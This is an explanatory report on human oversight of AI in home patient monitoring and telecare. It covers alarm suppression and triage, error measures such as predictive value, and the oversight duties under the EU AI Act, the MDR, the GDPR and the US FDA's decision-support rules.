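# Human oversight of AI in remote patient monitoring and telecare

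## What AI does in home monitoring, and what it means to oversee it

Remote patient monitoring (RPM) collects health data from patients outside a clinic or hospital for clinical staff to review. Telecare uses alarms and sensors in the home to alert a monitoring centre or carer to a fall, a long period of inactivity, a fire or another danger. Services in both fields can use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret these signals, for example to recognise an irregular heartbeat, estimate the risk that a patient will get worse, or withhold alarms that it classes as unimportant. Human oversight is the ability of named people to understand such a system, watch it work, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Where the AI sits between the sensor and the response strongly affects how much of that ability a nurse or alarm operator has in practice.

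### From sensor to response

A hypothetical but ordinary patient, a 79-year-old woman, came home two weeks ago after a hospital stay for heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. Each morning she steps on a connected scale, puts on a blood pressure cuff and clips an oxygen sensor to her finger. A wristband counts her steps. *Symptoms and causes of obstacles in AI-based telemonitoring* (Haas, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar daily routine in TIM-HF2, a heart failure programme whose patients also recorded a one-lead ECG (a trace of the heart's electrical activity) and rated how they felt.

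Once the patient has taken the measurements, a phone app or a hub in the home sends them to a server, where software removes faulty data, such as distortion from movement, and analyses the rest. If the result meets a preset condition, an alarm appears on a dashboard. A nurse reviews the alarm and decides whether it matters. If it does, the nurse phones the patient, asks a doctor to change the dose of the diuretic (the drug that removes excess fluid), or sends someone to the house.

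Monitoring software doesn't need AI to alert the clinical team when a patient's readings move outside agreed limits, as the platform does in NHS England's *A guide to setting up technology-enabled virtual wards*. Krieger (2026), in *From continuous signals to accountable care*, argues that fixed limits work badly for older people. One patient tolerates a systolic blood pressure of 105 well, while in another it signals dangerous hypotension. A drop from 5,000 to 2,500 steps a day is more informative than either number alone. Krieger proposes comparing each patient's readings with their own baseline and weighing the size and duration of a change, whether several signals move together, and the quality of the data. Nobody has yet tested this framework prospectively.

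Krieger calls an alarm "a request for attention, not a diagnosis" and says that before switching one on, a service should decide who receives it, how quickly that person must review it, what would confirm or refute it, and what happens next. Many services have not decided these things, and adding AI does not fix that. *Remote Patient Monitoring and the Need for a New Care Model* (Meda and Brennan-Davies, 2026), a narrative review that did not formally check study quality, cites research in which staff were often unsure who had to review the data, respond to alerts and follow up.

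### Where AI can enter

AI in home monitoring can detect a problem that is already happening or predict one that has not happened yet. Some smartwatches have algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared to flag atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, from pulse or ECG signals. Fall detectors also identify events that are already happening. An example of prediction is KardioInterakt, a German research project that ran from August 2022 to January 2026 and set out to find early signs of worsening heart failure in data from a new wearable sensor. A nurse can have an ECG taken to confirm a suspected arrhythmia, but she cannot confirm a prediction on the day and can only review the trends behind it.

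Other AI functions act on the alarms themselves. AI can suppress an alarm, so that no one sees it unless they look for it, or rank cases by urgency, which is a form of triage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a review of AI for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, describes an algorithm that sorts incoming transmissions into "safe", "caution" and "critical". It also describes an earlier system, by Rosier and colleagues, that combined pacemaker alerts with patients' histories and cut the notification workload by 84%. Reducing this workload is appealing because much of the data may need no response. In one study of implanted defibrillators that Meda and Brennan-Davies cite, only 6.6% of the data received required clinical action. But the 84% figure measures only the reduction in workload, and someone has to review the withheld alerts to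 find out whether any of them mattered. Ranking keeps every case on the list, but on a busy day staff may never reach the bottom, and a low rank then has the same effect as suppression.

AI can also act directly. It might message the patient to ask her to weigh herself again, hold a spoken conversation with someone who has pressed an alarm button, or call an ambulance. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a qualitative study of AI that starts actions on its own, reports that clinicians may need to see the system's current state, the steps it has taken, the steps it will take next, and the conditions under which it stops or hands over. An explanation of a single risk score does not include this information.

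### RPM, hospital at home and telecare

An error by the same software can cause a delay of a few hours in one service and a death in another, because the services look after different people and work at different speeds.

| | People at home | Who reviews | How fast help must come |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPM | Patients with a long-term illness or recently out of hospital | Nurses or other clinic staff, then a doctor for the harder cases | As the programme's own protocol sets it; the response is often a call or a change of medication |
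| Hospital at home | Acutely ill patients who would otherwise need a hospital bed | A clinical team under a named senior clinician | Day and night; in the US scheme, emergency personnel in the home within 30 minutes |
| Telecare | Mainly older or disabled people living at home | An operator in an alarm centre | The operator answers at once and sends a carer, a responder or an ambulance |

The British form of hospital at home is the "virtual ward". NHS England's *Virtual wards operational framework* excludes standalone remote monitoring from the term. A virtual ward must have staff from 8am to 8pm every day, arrangements for the remaining hours, and a daily round with a senior decision-maker. Stays should last no more than about 14 days. Other services, such as GP out-of-hours or the NHS 111 telephone line, often provide the out-of-hours cover, so the person who answers a night-time alarm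 may not know the patient or the monitoring software.

On its waiver form, CMS, the US federal agency that runs Medicare, asks each hospital whether it can give patients an immediate audio link to a nurse or doctor and get emergency personnel to the home within 30 minutes. The American Medical Association (AMA) lists the same 30-minute window for a patient who is deteriorating. In telecare, by contrast, an alarm centre, called an alarm receiving centre (ARC) in Britain, works around the clock, and its operator may have to judge a call from only a voice on the line, or from silence.

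### Measuring errors, in the software and in the staff

Sensitivity is the share of true events that a system flags. Suppose a service receives 1,000 readings a day, 20 of them from patients who are getting worse. If the software flags 18 of those 20, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-events that the system does not flag. If the software raises no alarm on 882 of the 980 readings from stable patients, its specificity is also 90%.

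The nurse's experience depends on a third figure, positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alarms that prove to be true or useful. In this example she receives 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so the PPV is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. If only 10 of the 1,000 readings came from deteriorating patients, the same software would produce 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and the PPV would fall to about 8%. Because most patients at home are stable on most days, even a fairly accurate system can fill a dashboard with alarms that need no action.

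Alarm load is the number of alarms per patient, or per reviewer, in a given time. A high load of false alarms can lead to alarm fatigue, which is a slower or weaker response after many alarms that needed no action. For example, a nurse who has opened forty harmless weight alarms since Monday might leave the next one until after lunch. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output. The definition in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, includes cases where the output contradicts other evidence or the clinician's own judgment. A nurse shows this bias by accepting a "low risk" label although the patient has just reported breathlessness, or by never opening a patient's chart because no alarm appeared.

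Any account of accuracy should include these human failures. If the software flags 18 of 20 deteriorating patients and staff respond in time to only 12 of those 18, the service as a whole has caught 60% of the deteriorating patients, regardless of the product's advertised sensitivity.

### Three ways to place a person

The usual terms for oversight come from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish unless a person takes part. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary on the EU AI Act from In Principle, interprets human in command as control over the system's aggregate behaviour only, with nobody examining individual cases.

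In home monitoring, a nurse is in the loop if she opens each flagged reading and chooses the response. She is on the loop if the software sends routine messages to patients while she watches a log of them and can interrupt. A clinical lead is in command if they approve the software for heart failure patients, exclude those on dialysis and look at monthly totals. Definitions vary somewhat. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* allows on-the-loop review to happen after the AI has acted, and perhaps to cover only some cases. It also describes a preliminary stage, silent deployment, in which the AI runs on live data while staff log its outputs but do not see them or use them in care.

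One product can fall under several arrangements at once, and product descriptions tend to hide this. Meda and Brennan-Davies propose a tiered model in which automated analysis handles most variation in the data without alerting a clinician, nurses take the signals that cross a threshold, and doctors take the cases that need a diagnosis or a change of treatment. The nurses are in the loop for the signals that reach them, but not for the readings that the automated tier filters out. Unless someone samples those readings, the only human control over them is the original decision to install the filter. A buyer who hears that a product keeps "a clinician in the loop" should ask which outputs that clinician sees.

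### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Even when AI outputs reach a person, review may offer little protection. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend a "clinician in the loop" approach, in which clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to a 2026 article in BMJ Future Health. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that a clinician's involvement protects patients only under four conditions. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarises them, the clinician must know the system, have time to weigh its outputs, have the authority to challenge it, and be able in practice to step in. Organisations would have to build in these conditions from procurement to decommissioning instead of relying on individual vigilance. Article 14 of the EU AI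 Act similarly requires that overseers can understand, override and interrupt a high-risk system.

The commentary does not test its argument, so a case helps to show what each condition requires. Over five days, the woman with heart failure gains 1.6 kg, her resting pulse rises from 72 to 84, and her daily steps halve. No single reading crosses a limit, but together they match Krieger's example of worsening heart failure, which should lead to a nurse's assessment and perhaps a review of her medication. The AI classes her as low risk. A nurse opens her entry, accepts the label and marks it as reviewed, so the audit log records a human approval.

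Perhaps the nurse had enough time and all the authority she needed, but nobody had told her that the model ignores step counts, and her dashboard did not show that the hospital had halved the patient's diuretic at discharge. She looked carefully and still had no grounds to doubt the label. The knowledge needed for oversight includes the patient's context as well as how the software works.

She may have that knowledge but too little time to use it. If she has sixty patients to clear in an hour, she can spend about one minute on this one, but checking it would take ten, because she would have to look at the week's trends, find the medication list and make a phone call. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, recommend that organisations measure the checking work that remains after automation, and protect time for it, before they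 count automation as extra capacity.

With ten minutes to spare, she recognises the pattern and thinks the label is wrong, but the protocol lets nurses refer a patient to the doctor only if the software rates the risk as medium or high. Her signature then records a disagreement she could not act on. A scoping review, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, makes the general point that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the signer has real authority over the decision. Atiku and colleagues consider an arrangement sound if a reviewer without the final say has a working escalation route, meaning a way to pass the case to someone with more authority or skill.

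In the final case, the protocol allows the nurse to overrule the software. At 7am the software messaged the patient that her readings were stable, and she decided to wait even though she had woken short of breath. When the nurse opens the case at 11am, her screen doesn't show the message or let her stop the next one. She phones the patient but gets no answer, and the service has no one to send until the next day. The nurse is allowed to intervene but has no means of doing so. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that clinicians must be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision, not just object to it.

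A service cannot make up for one missing condition with a surplus of another. A clearer explanation of the risk score would have helped the nurse who did not know about the step counts, but not the nurse with sixty patients, who could check only six in an hour at ten minutes each. Atiku and colleagues reach a similar view, but their evidence is limited for this purpose. They analysed 64 Reddit threads by health workers and others, mostly about discharge from hospital, and observed no AI system in use. They also give no figure for how much time or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the task and the reviewer.

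## Which oversight duties apply in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these conditions into legal duties, but only for high-risk systems, and none of those duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A service has to classify its product to find out which date applies, if either does. It also has to know whether the Act treats it as a provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, or a deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. In home monitoring, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer a hospital, clinic or alarm centre.

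### Is the software a medical device?

Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease. The manufacturer's label, instructions and sales material are the evidence of this intention. Software that reads a heart failure patient's weight and pulse to warn of worsening disease is a medical device, but a step counter sold for general fitness is not, even if a nurse looks at the steps. Telecare products are harder to classify. A pendant that only connects its wearer to an alarm centre has no obvious medical purpose, but the same pendant has one if its manufacturer advertises it for detecting epileptic seizures.

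Devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk. Two of the classification rules in Annex VIII of the MDR are relevant to remote monitoring. Rule 10 covers powered devices for diagnosis and monitoring, such as the oxygen sensor on a patient's finger, and Rule 11 covers software. Both put ordinary monitoring of vital signs in class IIa, but raise it to class IIb if the vital signs can change in a way that puts the patient in immediate danger. Rule 10 gives heart performance, breathing and the activity of the central nervous system as examples.

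Under Rule 11, the class also depends on how people use the software's output. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. If several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class.

Software that checks a stable patient's weight, pulse and blood pressure once a morning looks like class IIa when classified as monitoring software. The same company's software looks like class IIb when it continuously tracks a pneumonia patient's oxygen level on a virtual ward. But the morning software also informs decisions about diuretics, and a wrong "low risk" label could delay treatment until the patient needs to be hospitalized, so a strict reading of Rule 11 might put it in class IIb too. A buyer can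 look up the class in the manufacturer's declaration of conformity instead of working it out.

Oversight duties depend mainly on whether a device is in class I or a higher class. For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before they go on sale, must take part in the assessment. Most manufacturers of class I devices declare conformity themselves.

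### From medical device to high-risk AI

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must itself be a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Section A of Annex I includes the MDR. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, therefore concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices are automatically high-risk, and that only devices eligible for self-certification, such as certain class I devices, may not be. On this reading, the morning software and the virtual-ward software are both high-risk, whichever of the two middle classes they belong to.

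*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the term "safety component". AI intended only for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience no longer counts as having a safety function. The new definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health. That seems to cover an alarm filter that hides a real deterioration, even though a vendor could try to describe the filter as a convenience because it reduces nurses' work. The question arises only for a filter inside a larger device, because a filter that is a medical device in its own right is the product, not a component.

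### Telecare and triage software outside the device rules

Software that is not a medical device can still be high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls from natural persons, AI that dispatches or prioritises emergency first response services, including police, firefighters and medical aid, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

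Telecare fits this wording only in part. Someone who presses a pendant after a fall is a natural person making a call, but an alarm from a motion sensor may not be a call from a person. It is unclear whether an alarm centre that sends its own carer to the house is dispatching an emergency first response service. Software that analyses incoming alarm calls and ranks them by urgency comes closest to the text. In remote monitoring, a tool that sorts patients for a phone call the next day hardly counts as emergency triage, but one that chooses which virtual-ward patient gets an ambulance tonight probably does.

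The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to point 5(d). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft expressly treats AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, and a mental health chatbot that assesses urgency and directs the response could also fall in scope. The draft excludes appointment tools, patient identification systems and transcription tools for emergency calls. An alarm centre could therefore use AI to transcribe calls without the software being classed as high-risk, but it probably would be if it also proposed how urgent each call was. The consultation on the draft was open until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, and the examples may change before formal adoption.

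Under the draft guidelines, as reported by the legal news site Mondaq, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class by having an operator confirm every decision, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider must then document its assessment and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as health, so software that ranks callers by their medical history is unlikely to qualify.

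Point 5(a), which concerns access to essential public services, may also be relevant to councils that give out telecare equipment. The European Commission's draft examples treat AI as high-risk if it evaluates who is eligible for a preventive screening, but not if it only identifies people in need of preventive care. By the same reasoning, a model that decides who qualifies for a publicly funded alarm would probably be high-risk.

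The table applies these tests to some typical products. The entries are readings of the rules, not rulings on particular products.

| Product | Medical device? | Route into the high-risk class | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks heart failure patients by risk each morning | Yes, class IIa or higher | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Continuous oxygen and heart rate alarms on a virtual ward | Yes, class IIb | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
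| Software that ranks telecare calls by urgency | Usually not | Probably Annex III, point 5(d) | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that only transcribes telecare calls | No | None, on the draft guidelines | Never |
| Motion sensor that messages a relative after a quiet morning | Usually not | Probably none | Never |

Some products may fall into both groups, such as a medical device that also triages emergency patients. The Omnibus clarifies that their providers follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. Its recital on dates does not mention such products, so a cautious service would plan for the earlier date.

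### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4, reproduced with the 2026 amendments on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Suppose an update to the phone app stops forty patients' oxygen readings from arriving. If the dashboard shows only alarms, a nurse would see none from these patients and assume they were well. She can notice the fault if the screen also shows missing data, and she can judge how serious it is if she knows that the model keeps producing risk scores without the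 oxygen readings.

The people overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the AI Act mentions by name. To help a nurse do this, a provider might show her the week's readings before the risk label, or list recent patients whom the software rated as low risk and who then went into hospital. The Act requires only that she can stay aware of the bias, not that this awareness changes her decisions.

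The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.7 might mean a 70% chance of hospital admission within a month, or that the patient ranks above 70% of the others on the list. In a group where hardly anyone is getting worse, a patient could rank that high and still be in little danger. The nurse cannot tell from the number alone which meaning applies.

Article 14 also requires that the nurse can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and can disregard, override or reverse its output. A patient on dialysis may gain two kilograms between sessions and lose them again, so his nurse may want to ignore his weight-based score altogether. She can override a suppressed alarm only if she can find it, so a product without a visible list of suppressed alarms is hard to reconcile with this part of the Act. Some outputs are also hard to reverse fully. If the software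 cancels a home visit on Friday afternoon and the nurse discovers this on Monday, she can book another, but the patient has already spent the weekend without the visit.

The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Stopping a monitoring system is safe only if patients' readings still reach someone by another route.

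Providers can meet Article 14 by building oversight measures into the product, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, a guide for manufacturers by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives interfaces that let users override outputs as an example of a built-in measure. Before signing a contract, a hospital should find out which measures the provider expects it to carry out. If the instructions require a clinician to check all low-risk ratings once a week, for example, the hospital will need to find a clinician to do this.

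### What Article 26 requires of hospitals and alarm centres

Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In a heart failure clinic, competence might mean a nurse who can recognise fluid build-up from a weight trend. Her training would have to cover this product, including the inputs its model does not use. She has authority if she may refer a patient to the doctor despite the software's rating, and a protocol that forbids this would be difficult to defend once Article 26 applies. Support could be a cardiologist she can reach by phone late in the day and a technical contact who can explain why the scores changed overnight. An alarm operator on a night shift needs the same things in another form, above all permission to send an ambulance to a caller whom the software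 has ranked last.

Deployers must also make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control that data. In home monitoring, the clinic shares this control with the patient. The clinic chooses the scale and teaches the patient to use it, but can't see whether the patient has moved the scale onto a carpet or someone else has stepped on it. The clinic does fully control whom it enrols. If the developer tested the software on patients with a regular heartbeat and the clinic enrols many with atrial fibrillation, the clinic is responsible for the mismatch.

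The deployer must monitor the system while it is in use. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. The software company often holds these logs, so a service that wants to investigate a missed deterioration should secure access to them in the contract.

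Outsourcing can make it unclear who the deployer is. A town council may pay for a telecare service that a private alarm centre runs on software rented from a third company. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. This will often be the alarm centre, but it could be the council if the council decides how the software ranks calls. An alarm centre that starts using a general-purpose speech tool to rank emergency calls may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on much heavier duties.

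### Questions that the wording does not settle

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a number of patients per nurse, a maximum alarm load or a deadline for answering an alarm. Where deadlines exist, they come from national rules on telemonitoring, such as those in Germany and France. The Act also doesn't specify whether a nurse or a doctor should oversee the system, or whether someone must review every output or only a sample. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

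The Act covers all of van de Sande and colleagues' four conditions for meaningful oversight except time. A regulator could argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time, or that nobody can "effectively" oversee three hundred patients between two meetings. Both arguments are plausible, but an understaffed service could answer that it has complied with every duty the text explicitly states.

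Some of the detail may come from EN 18229-1, a technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (February 2026), from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, described the standard as still under development and planned for harmonisation under the AI Act. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. VDE expects the standard to give guidance on how to build oversight into a product, on the measures that deployers carry out, and on what instructions for use must contain, including the competence that overseers need. VDE does not list staffing ratios or response times among the topics.

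### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems under Annex III and in August 2027 for products under Annex I. The Omnibus postponed them because the standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

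Even the new dates will change little at first for many products. The Omnibus confirms a grace period for any type and model of system with at least one unit lawfully on the market before the relevant date. The company can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, a limit that matters for software that companies update every few months. A hospital could therefore buy a monitoring system in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14. Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advises medical technology companies, said of the draft that getting to market first might become a compliance strategy. Hospitals can protect themselves by writing the five abilities into the purchase contract.

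One duty in the AI Act already applies to every deployer, whatever the class of its system. The amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the staff's experience, the context of use and the people affected. Under the original wording, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Under the new wording, they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. An alarm centre that trains its operators on the limits of its call-ranking software has taken such a measure, while a centre that does nothing is in breach.

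The MDR also applies in full. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use and to equip devices that monitor clinical parameters with alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. But according to Hogan Lovells, the MDR currently contains no human oversight requirement. For example, the alarm rule helps ensure that a dangerous oxygen reading triggers a signal, but it does not require the manufacturer to let a nurse override software that classified the reading as harmless.

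Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions may generally use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with safeguards. AI that closes an alarm by itself, so that no help comes, could well count as making a decision covered by Article 22, depending on the case.

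A nurse's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if she really influences it. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A risk label that nurses accept without checking resembles such a score, but the case was about credit, and it is uncertain how far courts would extend the ruling to care. Even where Article 22 applies, it is a poor substitute for oversight because its main safeguard is a right to ask for human intervention, and a patient who doesn't know that software withheld her alarm has no reason to ask.

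Some countries have their own rules. Under France's bioethics law of August 2021, a health professional who uses a medical device with machine learning for prevention, diagnosis or care must make sure the patient knows about it and about the resulting interpretation. Professionals must have access to the patient data the system used and to its results, and its designers must make sure users can get an explanation of how it works. A French nurse is therefore already legally entitled to much of the information she needs to question a risk score, but the law does not give her a way to stop the system or the time to use that information.

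### The proposal to take medical devices out

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR (COM(2025) 1023) that would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. AI in medical devices would still be classified as "high-risk", but according to Baker McKenzie, manufacturers would face almost none of the obligations that go with that classification. Under the current wording of the Act, Section B products are directly subject only to the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing and some final provisions. Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to AI in medical devices.

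Supporters of the move object to duplication. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry association MedTech Europe argues that the risk to a patient who wears an AI-enabled glucose monitor is inseparable from the device, so a second procedure for the AI part would add no meaningful safety check. It maintains that the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, would still apply through the device rules. Baker McKenzie goes further and says the change rights a wrong, though it accepts that the AI Act deals more expressly with bias and the quality of training data. Osborne Clarke notes that the MDR and its draft amendments already contain some provisions relevant to transparency, human oversight and robustness.

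Doctors' and patients' groups see a loss of protection. CPME (2026), the Standing Committee of European Doctors, wants to delete the provision because it would make the AI Act's safeguards inapplicable, including human oversight, checks for bias and performance drift, and training for deployers. It adds that the Act already allows manufacturers to combine the two sets of paperwork. Health Action International, an advocacy group, opposed a similar amendment that members of the European Parliament proposed during the Omnibus negotiations. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that devices would stay "high-risk" in name without meaningful obligations, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into the MDR would not close the gap.

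Much depends on what legislators would add to the MDR in exchange. The Omnibus offers a precedent, because it moved machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect Article 14, so machinery makers will still have to design for human oversight. The requirements do not have to reflect Article 26. If legislators treated medical devices the same way, a monitoring system would still need an override function, but the hospital would lose its AI Act duty to assign a trained nurse with the authority to use it. The industry's assurance that nothing would be lost is therefore less convincing for staffing than for product design.

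The first attempt to move medical devices out of Section A, through the Omnibus, failed. Parliament wanted the move, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of rules, and the agreement of May 2026 left them there. The agreement also lets the Commission use delegated acts, due by 2 August 2027, to limit individual requirements where the MDR offers equivalent protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission would struggle to show equivalent protection for human oversight as long as the MDR has no human oversight requirement.

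MedTech Europe (2026) responded that the debate could continue in the MDR revision, and it has. In a June 2026 progress report, the Council of the EU recorded broad support for the revision's aims but no common position yet. In Parliament, the health committee's rapporteur published a draft report on 1 July that reworks the Commission's new classification rule for software. According to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*, neither the Commission's version nor the rapporteur's makes it much easier for software to qualify for class I.

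The committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* on the Romanian news site Calea Europeană. The committee supports removing requirements that the AI Act and the MDR both impose, and it wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices through delegated acts. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices, which could replace part of Article 26. The full Parliament was due to vote at its 14 to 17 December session, after which negotiations with the Council could begin.

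Until those negotiations produce a law, the date for medical devices remains 2 August 2028. If the move to Section B becomes law before then, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to most AI in remote patient monitoring. They would still apply from December 2027 to telecare software that ranks emergency calls and is not a medical device. An alarm operator could then have a stronger legal claim to training and authority than a nurse on a virtual ward.

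## Which oversight duties apply in the United States and the United Kingdom

Oversight duties in the United States and the United Kingdom come from several sources, including device regulation, payment schemes, clinical safety standards and data protection law. Many of these duties fall on the manufacturer, and most of the rules for care organisations are general and predate the AI they now cover. Neither country has a general law like Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which will require hospitals and alarm centres to assign trained people with the authority to overrule a high-risk system.

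### The four criteria that exempt software in the US

American law first asks whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians decide about individual patients, out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that binds neither companies nor the agency, sets out how the FDA interprets the exemption. A software function must meet all four criteria:

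1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as ECG electrodes and their electronics.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
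4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

Criterion 4 comes closest to human oversight. The FDA recommends that companies meet it by naming the intended users and patients, identifying the input data, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also flag missing or corrupted data. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, but the FDA still treats the software as a device because the clinician can't tell which information it used or which variables influenced its recommendation. The nurse whose software ignored step counts without her knowledge would have had the same problem.

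Under the EU AI Act, a product classed as high-risk must let people oversee it, whereas in the US, letting clinicians check the software's reasoning (Criterion 4) can keep it out of device regulation. Software that fails this criterion is a device, but the FDA may still allow it onto the market after reviewing its safety and effectiveness.

### Three home-monitoring products

A weekly summary for a nurse can be exempt under the Cures Act's separate exemption for software that only stores, transfers or displays data. If the summary also suggests what to do next, it has to meet the four criteria to be exempt. The FDA gives a similar example, in which software uses the age and average daily steps of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) to list options such as an office visit, a chest CT scan or a breathing test. The software is exempt if it also explains to the clinician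 how it analyses the steps, compares the patient with similar people, and identifies limitations such as days without data.

Software can lose the exemption if it produces a different kind of output. In another of the FDA's examples, software uses daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure to predict hospitalisation for heart failure. The FDA classes it as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports time-critical decisions. The FDA doesn't list Criterion 1 among its reasons, so the daily readings themselves don't disqualify the software. A summary that shows the nurse that a patient has gained 1.6 kg and suggests a phone call or a medication review could therefore reasonably qualify for the exemption, but it probably wouldn't if it predicted the patient's admission to hospital.

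Software that calculates a deterioration score from continuous signals is a device because it analyses a pattern. The FDA defines a "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal, and says that routine vital signs from separate clinic visits do not generally form one. It accepts that there is a continuum between the two, and its examples roughly show where the boundary lies. In those examples, software analyses a pattern when it looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings, checks a glucose sensor every 30 minutes, or checks five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a portable ECG recorder.

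Having a clinician review every score doesn't change this result, because the software must meet all four criteria and the review is relevant only to the fourth. Criterion 1 concerns the input data, and the software is still analysing a pattern even if a cardiologist approves each score. This makes some practical sense, although the FDA does not put it in these terms. A nurse can compare one blood pressure reading with a guideline, but she cannot check by eye a score calculated from 28,800 oxygen readings, the number a sensor produces in eight hours at one reading a second.

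An activity monitor that its manufacturer does not market for a medical purpose is not a medical device, so the requirements do not apply to it. The FDA also has separate policies of not enforcing the requirements for some low-risk software that is a device.

An alarm sent directly to the patient fails Criterion 3, however accurate it is, because the patient is not a health care professional. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device and regulates it under its other digital health policies. One of its examples is a calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take, which also fails Criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical. Sending a copy of the alarm to a nurse would not change this, because the software would still have a patient-facing function.

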